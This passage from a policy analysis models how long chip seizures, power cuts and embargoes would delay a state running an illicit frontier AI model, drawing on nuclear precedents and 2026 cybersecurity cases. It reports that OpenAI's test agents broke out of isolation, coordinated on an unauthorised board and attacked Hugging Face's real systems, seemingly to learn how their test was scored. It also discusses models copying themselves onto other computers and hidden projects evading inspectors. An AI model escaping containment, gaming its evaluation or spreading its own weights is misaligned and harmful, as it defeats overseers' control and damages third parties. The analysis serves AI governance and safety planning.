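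This calculation extrapolates from rough figures, and it probably overstates the danger from a violator whose hardware cannot grow. It holds f constant and ignores that new ideas get harder to find. It also implies that any lead grows when hardware is equal, which did not happen among public laboratories in 2025 and 2026, when rivals could copy and buy from the leader. It may understate the danger if the gain per point keeps rising.

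### Plan A's covert project

In one branch of Plan A, the AI Futures Project considered a violator with very little hardware, a hidden Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research. One reader took the branch to imply that the project's AI would match top human experts around 2043 and reach superintelligence around 2044.

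A hidden stock of that size is plausible. Astral Codex Ten reports the Project's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and the remaining 1.5% of 200 million is 3 million. The Project's median estimate was that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal would divert 1.5 million, without allowing for the chance of detection. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers have already brought a comparable number into China, between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. But evading American export controls is easier than hiding a data centre from inspectors of both governments.

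The reader found the timetable baffling. The pause takes full effect in early 2030, and superintelligence arrives in 2031 in the scenario where everyone keeps racing. The reader asked why the covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially when Plan A makes nearly all research public. The reader also asked why the project seemed to start from models below the level of top experts when models at that level were already in wide use.

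The Project replied that progress depends heavily on compute, and that the covert project has far too little of it. It conceded that some methods would leak. Plan A's preference for hardware is meant to limit such leaks.

The rule for v gives a similar answer. With 500,000 chips against 100 million doing research, f is 0.005. At ε = 0.5 and without a speed-up, v is 0.07, so a year's work takes 14 years, or until 2044 counting from 2030. The exact match is a coincidence, because other reasonable inputs give very different results. At ε = 0.7, the work would take 41 years. The Project has described such a project as having about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. If that is the right comparison, the work takes 5.5 years at ε = 0.5.

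The timetable is equally sensitive to the speed-up. With s = 4, the 14 years become three and a half. The Project expects that a covert team could hardly use lawful expert-level models for its research, because governments would monitor what those models did. That monitoring would not cover an illicit model running on hidden chips. A decade is therefore a reasonable estimate only if the violator's own model contributes little for most of that time.

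A new method could also make hardware matter much less. Another commenter pointed out that a human brain may need only about a petaFLOP per second (10^15 operations), so a hidden project might have the computing power of a very large number of brains. The Project answered that such sudden improvements are rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. It estimated a roughly 10% chance that a covert project reaches expert-level AI undetected before 2040, compared with a 50% chance that the deal itself dissolves or badly degrades.

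Gan's catch-up times of months and the Project's timetable of more than a decade apply to different violators. Gan's follower is a state that redirects its whole programme and has a large share of its rival's hardware, which keeps growing. With half the lawful side's chips and ε = 0.5, it would take only 17 months to do a year's work, even without further growth or a speed-up. The covert project is a hidden remnant with half a percent of the lawful side's chips. A government might begin with such a remnant and seize its declared chips once others had discovered it.

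### When an early lead becomes permanent

A violator that no longer has to hide can also use its model to get richer and buy more hardware. Sytsma models this process for two competing economies. A "decisive economic advantage" exists when an early lead widens by itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance.

The model tracks the gaps between the two economies in the quality of their AI (x), how widely they deploy it (z) and their hardware (h), all in logarithms. After the initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

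change in x = λx·x + β·min(z, h)

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

change in h = μ·y + λh·h

Here y is the income gap, which grows with x and z. A negative λ means a gap tends to close as followers imitate and invest. At λx = −0.14, for example, the quality gap halves in about five years. The other terms work against this. Using AI widely yields experience that improves it (β), better AI gets used more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The term with τ slows deployment when there are too few chips to run it.

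An early lead can become permanent in several ways:

- If λx is positive, better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI. This is the intelligence explosion.
- If hardware is plentiful and βρ > λxλz, deployment and quality reinforce each other faster than imitation closes the gaps.
- If hardware is scarce and βμ > λx(λh + μ), the leader's income buys chips, which allow more deployment and so better AI.

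The last two do not require AI that improves itself. If λx and λz are both −0.2, their product is 0.04, so β and ρ of 0.25 each, with a product of 0.0625, are enough to make the lead grow, even though either gap would close on its own.

Sytsma ran the model with thousands of random combinations of values. About 80% of the runs diverged, whether the head start lasted three or 24 months. A longer head start mainly made the outcome more extreme. When investment responded quickly, the leader became at least 100 times as rich within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a 24-month head start.

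The conditions for divergence are more useful than these shares, which should not be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, and that range alone put an intelligence explosion in more than 60% of the runs. The upper limit combines Eth and Davidson's estimates with an assumption that a quarter of the speed-up persists as a gap between the two sides. For β and ρ, Sytsma used the full range from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence to narrow it.

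Of the runs that reached a 100-fold income gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion, and those runs took about ten years on average to reach the gap. That is slow compared with a response that takes months, but an illicit model could become decisive much sooner by other means. The simulation does not cover misuse or loss of control, and it assumes that AI can completely replace human labour.

A hidden violator can hardly benefit from the economic loops, because deploying its model across an economy would reveal it. The loops matter when a large state keeps an illicit model after discovery and uses it openly. Trade restrictions and limits on chip supplies could then weaken the loops. Sytsma simulated responses that begin when the leader is already five times as rich, and found that they can delay or prevent an advantage built on deployment and investment. Such responses generally fail once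 an intelligence explosion is established, so chip restrictions meant to prevent one have to take effect while the violator's research still depends mainly on people.

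## Working out which uses a response can delay, and for how long

Taking away a violator's chips slows work on its next model but may do little to limit use of the model it already has. The effect depends on what the violator wants to do. Some uses need a few chips for a few days, while others need tens of thousands of chips, factories and years of testing. The delay therefore has to be estimated separately for each use, because a response that delays one use by three years may not delay another at all.

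### How few chips a finished model needs

Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. The size of the model's weights gives a rough minimum for that number. He puts the largest open-weight models at about one terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 H100s can hold one copy. MIRI's draft agreement would let clusters of up to 16 H100s go undeclared, which would be just enough to run such a model.

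The table shows what a violator that planned to use 50,000 H100s could run after losing most of them. The power figures assume 1.6 kilowatts per chip, the ratio at the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, which has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts.

| H100s left | Share of the plan | Copies of a one-terabyte model | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100% | 3,125 | 79 megawatts |
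| 5,000 | 10% | 312 | 7.9 megawatts |
| 500 | 1% | 31 | 0.8 megawatts |
| 16 | 0.03% | 1 | 25 kilowatts |

Each copy can work on many tasks at once, so the number of AI agents could be much higher than the number of copies.

Inspectors cannot verify that a violator has deleted its model, partly because ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves more copies as it runs. Surveillance that starts on the day of discovery also cannot rule out earlier copying. A response can still limit how many copies run.

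Scher and Thiergart suggest securing a data centre so well that model weights cannot leave it, and monitoring that site closely. This could work for a model whose weights have never left the site. Once a copy may be elsewhere, inspectors would have to watch every cluster able to run it, including very small ones. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult.

It also matters how many people hold copies of the weights. If the violator has shared them with only a small group, authorities might still stop them from spreading further. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, seizing the violator's chips achieves little. A model that could find computers and copy itself onto them would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers measures as extreme as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, but doubts that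 even these would be enough.

### Sorting uses by hardware and time

The ranges in this table are rough judgements for sorting uses, not measurements.

| Use | Hardware | Time to take effect | Effect of losing 99% of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operation | A few chips to a few hundred | Days to weeks | Fewer simultaneous attacks, little delay |
| Automated AI research | Tens of thousands of chips or more | Months | Delay of years if the violator cannot replace them |
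| Weapons development | Many chips for design, then factories and tests | Years | Delay to unfinished design work only |
| Economic or military build-up | Chips in proportion to the workforce or forces they run | Years | Delay of years if the violator cannot replace them |

A weapon that needs little industry, as some biological weapons might, belongs closer to the first row than the third.

### Cyber operations

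In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

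According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. Containment began nine days after the attack started, even though the agents were OpenAI's own. A government responding to a foreign violator would be unlikely to act faster, and an embargo that takes weeks to organise would start after such an operation had ended.

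The incident is weaker evidence about hardware, because the agents belonged to a large laboratory and had access to far more than 16 chips. A small cluster can hold a frontier model but may not be able to run it for long enough, or on enough tasks, to do serious damage. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were bigger and reasoned for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running one version of o3 on a set of puzzles. Barnett notes that if a dangerous operation needs that much inference, it may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

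Gaining access to real systems also doesn't necessarily lead to damage on a national scale. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026, summarised in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5. But a violator might save its model for one important target, and a survey of the public would not detect that.

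Seizing the main data centre would reduce the number of targets the violator could attack at once, which matters if its plan depends on disabling many systems at the same time. A power cut would do the same while it lasted, but a site with 500 chips needs less than a megawatt, which backup generators can supply. Chip denial, which stops the violator buying replacements, has almost no effect on an operation that needs only its remaining chips. Physical damage has the same limits as seizure unless it reaches every site. For this use, repairing the flaws in likely targets should delay the violator longer than any action against its hardware.

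### Automated AI research

Losing chips does much more to slow automated research, because its demand for chips can grow very quickly. According to *Data Insights*, the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month. Losing hardware would soon slow a violator that wanted to work in the same way. The violator would also still need its staff, since in October 2026 Epoch AI answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research.

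Seizing chips slows the violator until it replaces them. A power cut delays the violator for about as long as it lasts, because the chips survive and work resumes at the old pace. States could make power cuts more dependable by agreement. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, they might disconnect their own chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. Force can destroy both the chips and the building, but only if a government is willing to use it. Barnett thinks some leaders would hesitate, though those worried enough to restrain their own AI programmes would probably follow through.

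All these measures have to reach most of the violator's chips, not just its most prominent site. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because advances in distributed training will let many sites train a model together. Destroying the most prominent of ten equal-sized sites would remove only a tenth of the hardware.

Even if a response set v to zero, the lead would shrink only if the lawful side advanced, and the violator would keep any methods its model had already discovered.

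### Weapons and economic build-up

A model can do the design stage of weapons development on chips, but building and testing also require physical work. Suppose design takes six months on the full hardware, and building and testing take another three years. Seizing the chips in month three interrupts the design work, but seizing them in month seven delays nothing, because the violator already has the design. From then on, a response would have to target factories, materials and test sites. These are harder to hide than a file, and three years leaves much more time to find them.

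An economic or military build-up keeps needing chips after it starts, because every AI worker and every autonomous weapon directed from a data centre uses inference. Epoch AI has estimated that the planned expansion of computing power could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. A state with 1% of that capacity might run an AI workforce only about 1% as large as the American one. Denying it new chips would therefore limit the build-up for as long as the denial lasted.

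Even without a response, this use probably also starts slowly. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own daily work. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on its index, but none met its standard for an employee. An illicit model might be much better, but the violator would still have to reorganise its firms or armed forces around it.

### How long chip denial lasts

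Suppose a response leaves the violator with a share q of the hardware it meant to use, and the hardware needed to run a given capability falls by a factor r each year. The same logic as in the replication formula then gives the time until the remaining chips can do what the full set could have done at the start:

time until the original scale returns = ln(1 / q) / ln(r)

With 1% of the hardware left and r = 5, this is 4.61 / 1.61, or 2.9 years.

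| Hardware left | r = 1.8 | r = 3 | r = 5 | r = 10 | r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 1% | 7.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 0.1% | 11.8 years | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |

Few uses need all of the intended hardware. If a use needs only a share n of it, the wait is ln(n / q) / ln(r), or zero if q is at least n. At r = 5, a research programme that could work with a quarter of the planned chips would wait two years rather than 2.9. A cyber operation that needed 16 of the 50,000 chips would not wait, because the violator still has 500.

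The violator also doesn't have to sit idle until enough capacity returns. It can start at once and work slowly. If a task would take T years on the full hardware, and a small number of chips can do it in pieces, it takes

time to finish = ln(1 + T × ln(r) / q) / ln(r)

If nothing improved, three months of full-scale work would take 25 years on 1% of the hardware. At r = 5, it would take 2.3 years. A week of full-scale work would take about ten and a half months at r = 5, instead of nearly two years with no improvement. In the weapons example, a seizure in month three would therefore delay the end of the design stage by about two years.

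### Where the rates come from

The rates of 5 and 10 come from Gundlach and colleagues' analysis of what it cost to run benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) by the cheapest price for each model, and then estimated

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores can hardly move. The price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of exp(−β₂) each year. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

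On graduate-level science questions, prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On competition mathematics the factor was 11.7, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. For software engineering the central estimate was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so prices might not have fallen at all. On the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

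The rate of 50 is the median in an earlier Epoch AI dataset, in which prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. For each of six benchmarks, Epoch AI found the cheapest model that reached a given score at each date and fitted a trend to the prices. Matching GPT-4 on the science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. Using only data since January 2024 raised the median from 50 to 200.

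These high figures are a poor basis for an estimate today. The dataset leaves out reasoning models, which write much longer answers, and some models may have scored well because their developers trained them for the tests. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives both reasons for caution and puts the fall in cost "very roughly" at 5- to 10-fold a year. In its main example, the cost of scoring about 27% on a set of very hard mathematics problems fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the fall at 13-fold a year.

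Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower price decline by combining 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale similar to Epoch AI's. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given quality fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7, with no fall in the last six months. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, whereas the other studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. The other studies' approach fits this purpose better because a violator would look for the cheapest way to do its task.

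### Why prices are an imperfect guide to hardware

A violator does not pay market prices, so it needs to know how many chips a task takes. Prices also reflect competition, profits and better hardware. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove these influences by studying only open-weight models, which many companies can offer, and allowing for a 30% annual fall in the cost of hardware. After these adjustments, prices still fell by a factor of about 3 a year. This rate is closer to what a violator cut off from new chips could achieve.

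Changes in profit margins can make prices fall faster or slower than hardware needs. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that fierce competition has pushed prices down, which can make them fall faster. But the same article puts Anthropic's margin at −94% in 2024 and about 40% in 2025, so the company spent $1.94 for each dollar of revenue in the first year and $0.60 in the second. Its costs therefore fell by about three times the factor that its prices did, which price data alone would not show.

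A violator that has one finished model and few chips faces a more serious problem. Prices have fallen mostly because new models match older ones at a lower cost. In Zhu's data, prices for models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. To benefit from the rest of the trend, the violator would have to train a smaller model as good as the one it has, but the response has taken away the hardware for training.

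*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that a tenfold cut in the computation needed for inference takes 10 to 100 times as much computation in training. If the original training run used 50,000 chips for four months, ten times as much computation would take 500 chips more than three centuries. Better methods would shorten this, and distillation from the illicit model could shorten it a great deal. But heavily distilled models seem more brittle, according to Epoch AI, and they do unusually well on benchmarks compared with other work.

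The violator can still improve the software that runs its existing model. *Data Insights* gives a rough indication of how much this might help. It reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much work. Some of that gain may have come from newer chips better suited to running agents, which the violator would not have.

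If chip denial holds, r of about 3 seems a reasonable central assumption, and 1.8 is possible for a violator that can't train a replacement. With 1% of the hardware left, these rates give delays of 4.2 and 7.8 years. A government that has to be ready before the violator recovers should plan for r = 10, which gives a delay of two years. It should also allow for the possibility that the illicit model itself finds ways to run on less compute.

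Small-scale uses can resume sooner, whatever the rate. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Companies with large training clusters made those models. If a similar model as capable as the illicit one became public, denying the violator data-centre chips would no longer prevent small-scale use.

### Buying chips and rebuilding

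All these delays assume that the violator cannot replace its hardware. If it can, the delay may end much sooner, once it has bought new chips and has somewhere to put them. It can do both at the same time, so

rebuilding time = months before purchases can begin + the longer of delivery time and construction time

A violator that loses its building but keeps its chips has to wait only for construction, which takes four to 12 months at the fastest sites, on the figures given earlier. If it loses only the chips, the delay is however long replacements take to arrive, which is hard to estimate. Epoch AI reports that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand continues to exceed supply, so even a lawful buyer may have to wait.

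Cost is unlikely to stop a large state from replacing its hardware. The largest known AI data centre cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent, so replacing a site with 50,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $2.5 billion. A violator might also replace only part of its hardware. If running the model took a fifth as much hardware after one year (r = 5), a violator that had replaced a fifth of its hardware by then could run the model at the original scale after one year instead of 2.9 years.

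Smuggling shows how much a leaky embargo could change the estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, $3 billion would buy about 96,000, or 4,000 a month. (The true number would be lower, because servers contain other expensive parts.)

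Suppose a state sent all those chips to one project that had 500 left out of 50,000. After six months, the project would have 24,500 chips. At r = 5, the original workload would need only about 22,400, so the project could already run more than that workload. Chip denial expected to last almost three years would have lasted less than six months. Construction could then take longer than replacing the chips, and damage to the building or its power supply might delay the violator more than the embargo did.

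## What delays of months have bought in past cases

The delays calculated so far range from zero to several years. How much a delay helps depends on how people use it. Governments have achieved delays of this length before, mostly while trying to keep rivals from getting nuclear weapons, and enough time has passed to compare what officials claimed at the time with what happened later. The AI cases date only from 2026, but in one the company counted what defenders repaired.

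### Four years as the only nuclear power

The American monopoly on atomic bombs is the nuclear case most like a finished illicit model, because the weapon already existed and only one state had it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test in July 1945.

Predictions of how long the American nuclear monopoly would last differed widely. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, told the Secretary of War that a technically capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who directed the bomb project, expected it to take about 20. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Bush and Conant were right partly because Soviet spies had passed on the American design, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied.

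The nuclear monopoly did not let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet government refused. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union began a blockade of West Berlin that lasted almost a year. Historians still argue about whether the bomb deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Deterrence would have been a real benefit, but well short of dominance. The Western allies did use the time to found NATO, almost five months before the first Soviet nuclear test.

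The advantage was not decisive, partly because the United States had few bombs, about a dozen in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that even the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender. The American government was also unwilling to start a war to exploit its lead. The 49 months of exclusivity therefore shouldn't be treated as 49 months of decisive advantage, although a less restrained government might have gained more from them.

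### Osirak and Stuxnet

The other nuclear cases are attempts to stop a state before it had a weapon. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that was not yet operating. Supporters of the raid argue that it kept Iraq from having a bomb by the Gulf War of 1991, which would mean a delay of up to ten years. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid delayed Iraq substantially. One of his reasons is that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, so Iraq lost less than the conventional account assumes.

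Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that Israel's 1981 raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. That programme was very inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was close to a nuclear weapons capability. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the danger, and Israel could not have counted on either in 1981.

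The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* summarises research on such strikes and warns that they can drive a programme underground and create a false sense of security. The same could happen after a strike on a violator's data centre. If the violator moved its remaining chips to hidden sites, outsiders would no longer know its share of the hardware, so they could only guess how fast it was progressing.

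Stuxnet was a computer worm, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, that attacked the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain, and identified the worm as a possible cause. In 2012 The New York Times reported internal American estimates that the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years.

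A 2011 report by Albright's institute, quoted by Dawn, concluded that Stuxnet had delayed Iran's centrifuge programme in 2010 but not the build-up of low-enriched uranium. In *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011*, Albright and Stricker judged that Iran had largely recovered. Barzashka (2013) was more sceptical in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calling the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and inconclusive. She judged the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed, and suggested that Iran may even have benefited. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

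Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates count different things. Iran lost perhaps a year if the delay is measured by working centrifuges, but it may have lost no time if the measure is enriched uranium. The uranium is the better measure because a bomb is made from it. Someone estimating the effect of seizing a violator's chips could make a similar mistake by counting the lost chips without considering what the remaining ones can do.

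### A year of warning by agreement

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock so that Iran would need at least 12 months, instead of two or three, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Critics, including Albright's institute, calculated that Iran could do it faster by reinstalling centrifuges it had removed.

The year of breakout time was supposed to give inspectors time to notice a breach and governments time to agree on sanctions or, failing that, to use force. Governments never had to test whether a year was enough. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran went on to exceed the limits, and in early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

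The useful part of this precedent for AI is the negotiators' method, which was to estimate how long a response would take and then set limits that would allow that much time. But the year they planned for would end once Iran had enough material for a bomb. If an AI breach is discovered only after training, the violator has already passed the equivalent point because it has the trained model.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

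Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 21 June. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects the official claims about the delay to Iran's program, and CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* adds the view of two outside experts.

| Source of the estimate | What it measures | Estimate |
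|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | Setback to the programme | "maybe a few months" |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Time to resume enrichment | A matter of months |
| James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, outside experts | Time to build a weapon | About a year |
| Pentagon, on 2 July | Setback to the programme | One to two years |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | Time to rebuild the three sites | Years |
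| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Setback to Iran's ability to build weapons | Many years |

The longest estimates came from the governments that carried out the strikes. But the estimates measure different things, so more than one could be correct. Iran might need years to rebuild three plants and still be able to build a bomb sooner in a smaller, undeclared one.

Later American assessments support the lower figures. Mahoning Matters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (May 2026) reports that American agencies believed before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards that it would need nine months to a year. The strikes therefore delayed Iran by about six months, and the Pentagon's public figure overstated the delay by a factor of two to four.

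Two months of renewed war in 2026 did not change the estimate. American forces had mainly attacked conventional military targets, and Iran still had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, thought the uranium was probably in underground sites too deep for American bombs to reach. The delay may be longer than estimated because Israel had also killed leading nuclear scientists. Albright said the killings added significant uncertainty about whether Iran could build a working bomb.

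Nine months to a year is how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. Iran denies wanting one, and American intelligence agencies say it halted its warhead work in 2003. So the fact that Iran had no bomb by November 2026, 17 months after the strikes, doesn't show that the strikes delayed it longer than the agencies thought.

The strikes also ended most inspections of Iranian facilities, which had been taking place almost daily. In November 2026, The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that inspectors still could not verify where the 440 kilograms were. Governments may therefore have less warning of a breakout than they had before the strikes. If Iran needs nine months to break out and nobody notices for seven, governments have two months to respond. With near-daily inspections and a breakout time of three months, they might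 have had almost the full three.

Diplomats made little use of the delay gained in June 2025. Israel had attacked two days before a planned sixth round of American-Iranian talks. A second war followed, and by November 2026 negotiations on new limits had not begun.

### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix it first. In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic explained that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

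Anthropic expected the delay to be too short to finish defending the world's systems. According to the launch statement quoted by Nolan (2026) in Fortune, that work "might take years", while AI would probably advance substantially within months. In early June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which is 8 to 14 months after the announcement.

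Some rivals caught up faster. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network within weeks, and Kimi K3 completed the network about three months after Mythos Preview, though less reliably. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* overstated the case in June when it said the capabilities worrying intelligence agencies were "already loose, downloadable and impossible to recall". The Chinese model it singled out, GLM-5.2, had caught up on cyber skills only with models that predated Mythos Preview. The claim became more plausible in the summer, when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights.

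Anthropic also widened access itself, adding about 150 organisations in June, including power, water and healthcare providers. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that a successor was available through the company's code-scanning product. By October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, vetted security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic therefore limited its best hacking models to a small group for between four and six months, but rivals had ended that exclusivity well before then.

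### What defenders repaired

Anthropic also used the model to search open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms check many of the suspected flaws before Anthropic reports them to the maintainers, who have to write the patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives Anthropic's public count as of 22 May. The November figures come from an updated version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and the number of suspected flaws in May comes from the Project Glasswing update.

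| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that pace of patching, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic reported no new flaws, which fits the prediction that the work might take years.

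In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw is published, Anthropic was probably missing some patches, and maintainers were overloaded, with some asking it to slow down. The 90 days have since passed for the 1,596 flaws reported by May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws had no known patch more than five months later.

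*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It counts only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 15 more than in September, and compares them with all 37,966 findings. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeats the number. But most of the 37,966 are candidates that Anthropic has not yet reported, so maintainers have had no chance to fix them. VulnCheck also found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed, which suggests the ledger is incomplete. The dashboard's 629 out of 5,087 is a fairer measure of repair, although it too depends on Anthropic's records.

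In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier questioned the patch rate and also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). He objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. If he is right that Mythos was no better, withholding it gained even less time, because attackers could already have found flaws just as well with other models.

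Organisations that repair their own code have done better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The partners' overall results are harder to judge. CNA reports that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches released so far. If each patch fixed one flaw, about 7% of the verified flaws would have been patched. The data come from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic believes the true numbers are at least five times higher.

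None of these counts measures how much safer the software became. A released patch protects only the users who install it, and a hundred minor repairs may matter less than one in a power grid's control software. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. This could mean the patches arrived in time, or that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers. A better test would be to run the same model against the same systems at the start and end of the interval and compare how often it broke in.

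Anthropic has since concluded that defenders can't count on months of secrecy. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 the company will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, because other models increasingly find the same flaws. It will negotiate longer deadlines for critical infrastructure and for flaws in the internet's basic protocols. Both are probably among the targets a violator would value most, and they take the longest to repair.

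### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted particular uses of it. On 1 September 2026 it classified the model as its first at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and it began a rollout two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber features. This kind of restriction works only while OpenAI controls every copy of the weights, so nobody could impose it on a violator.

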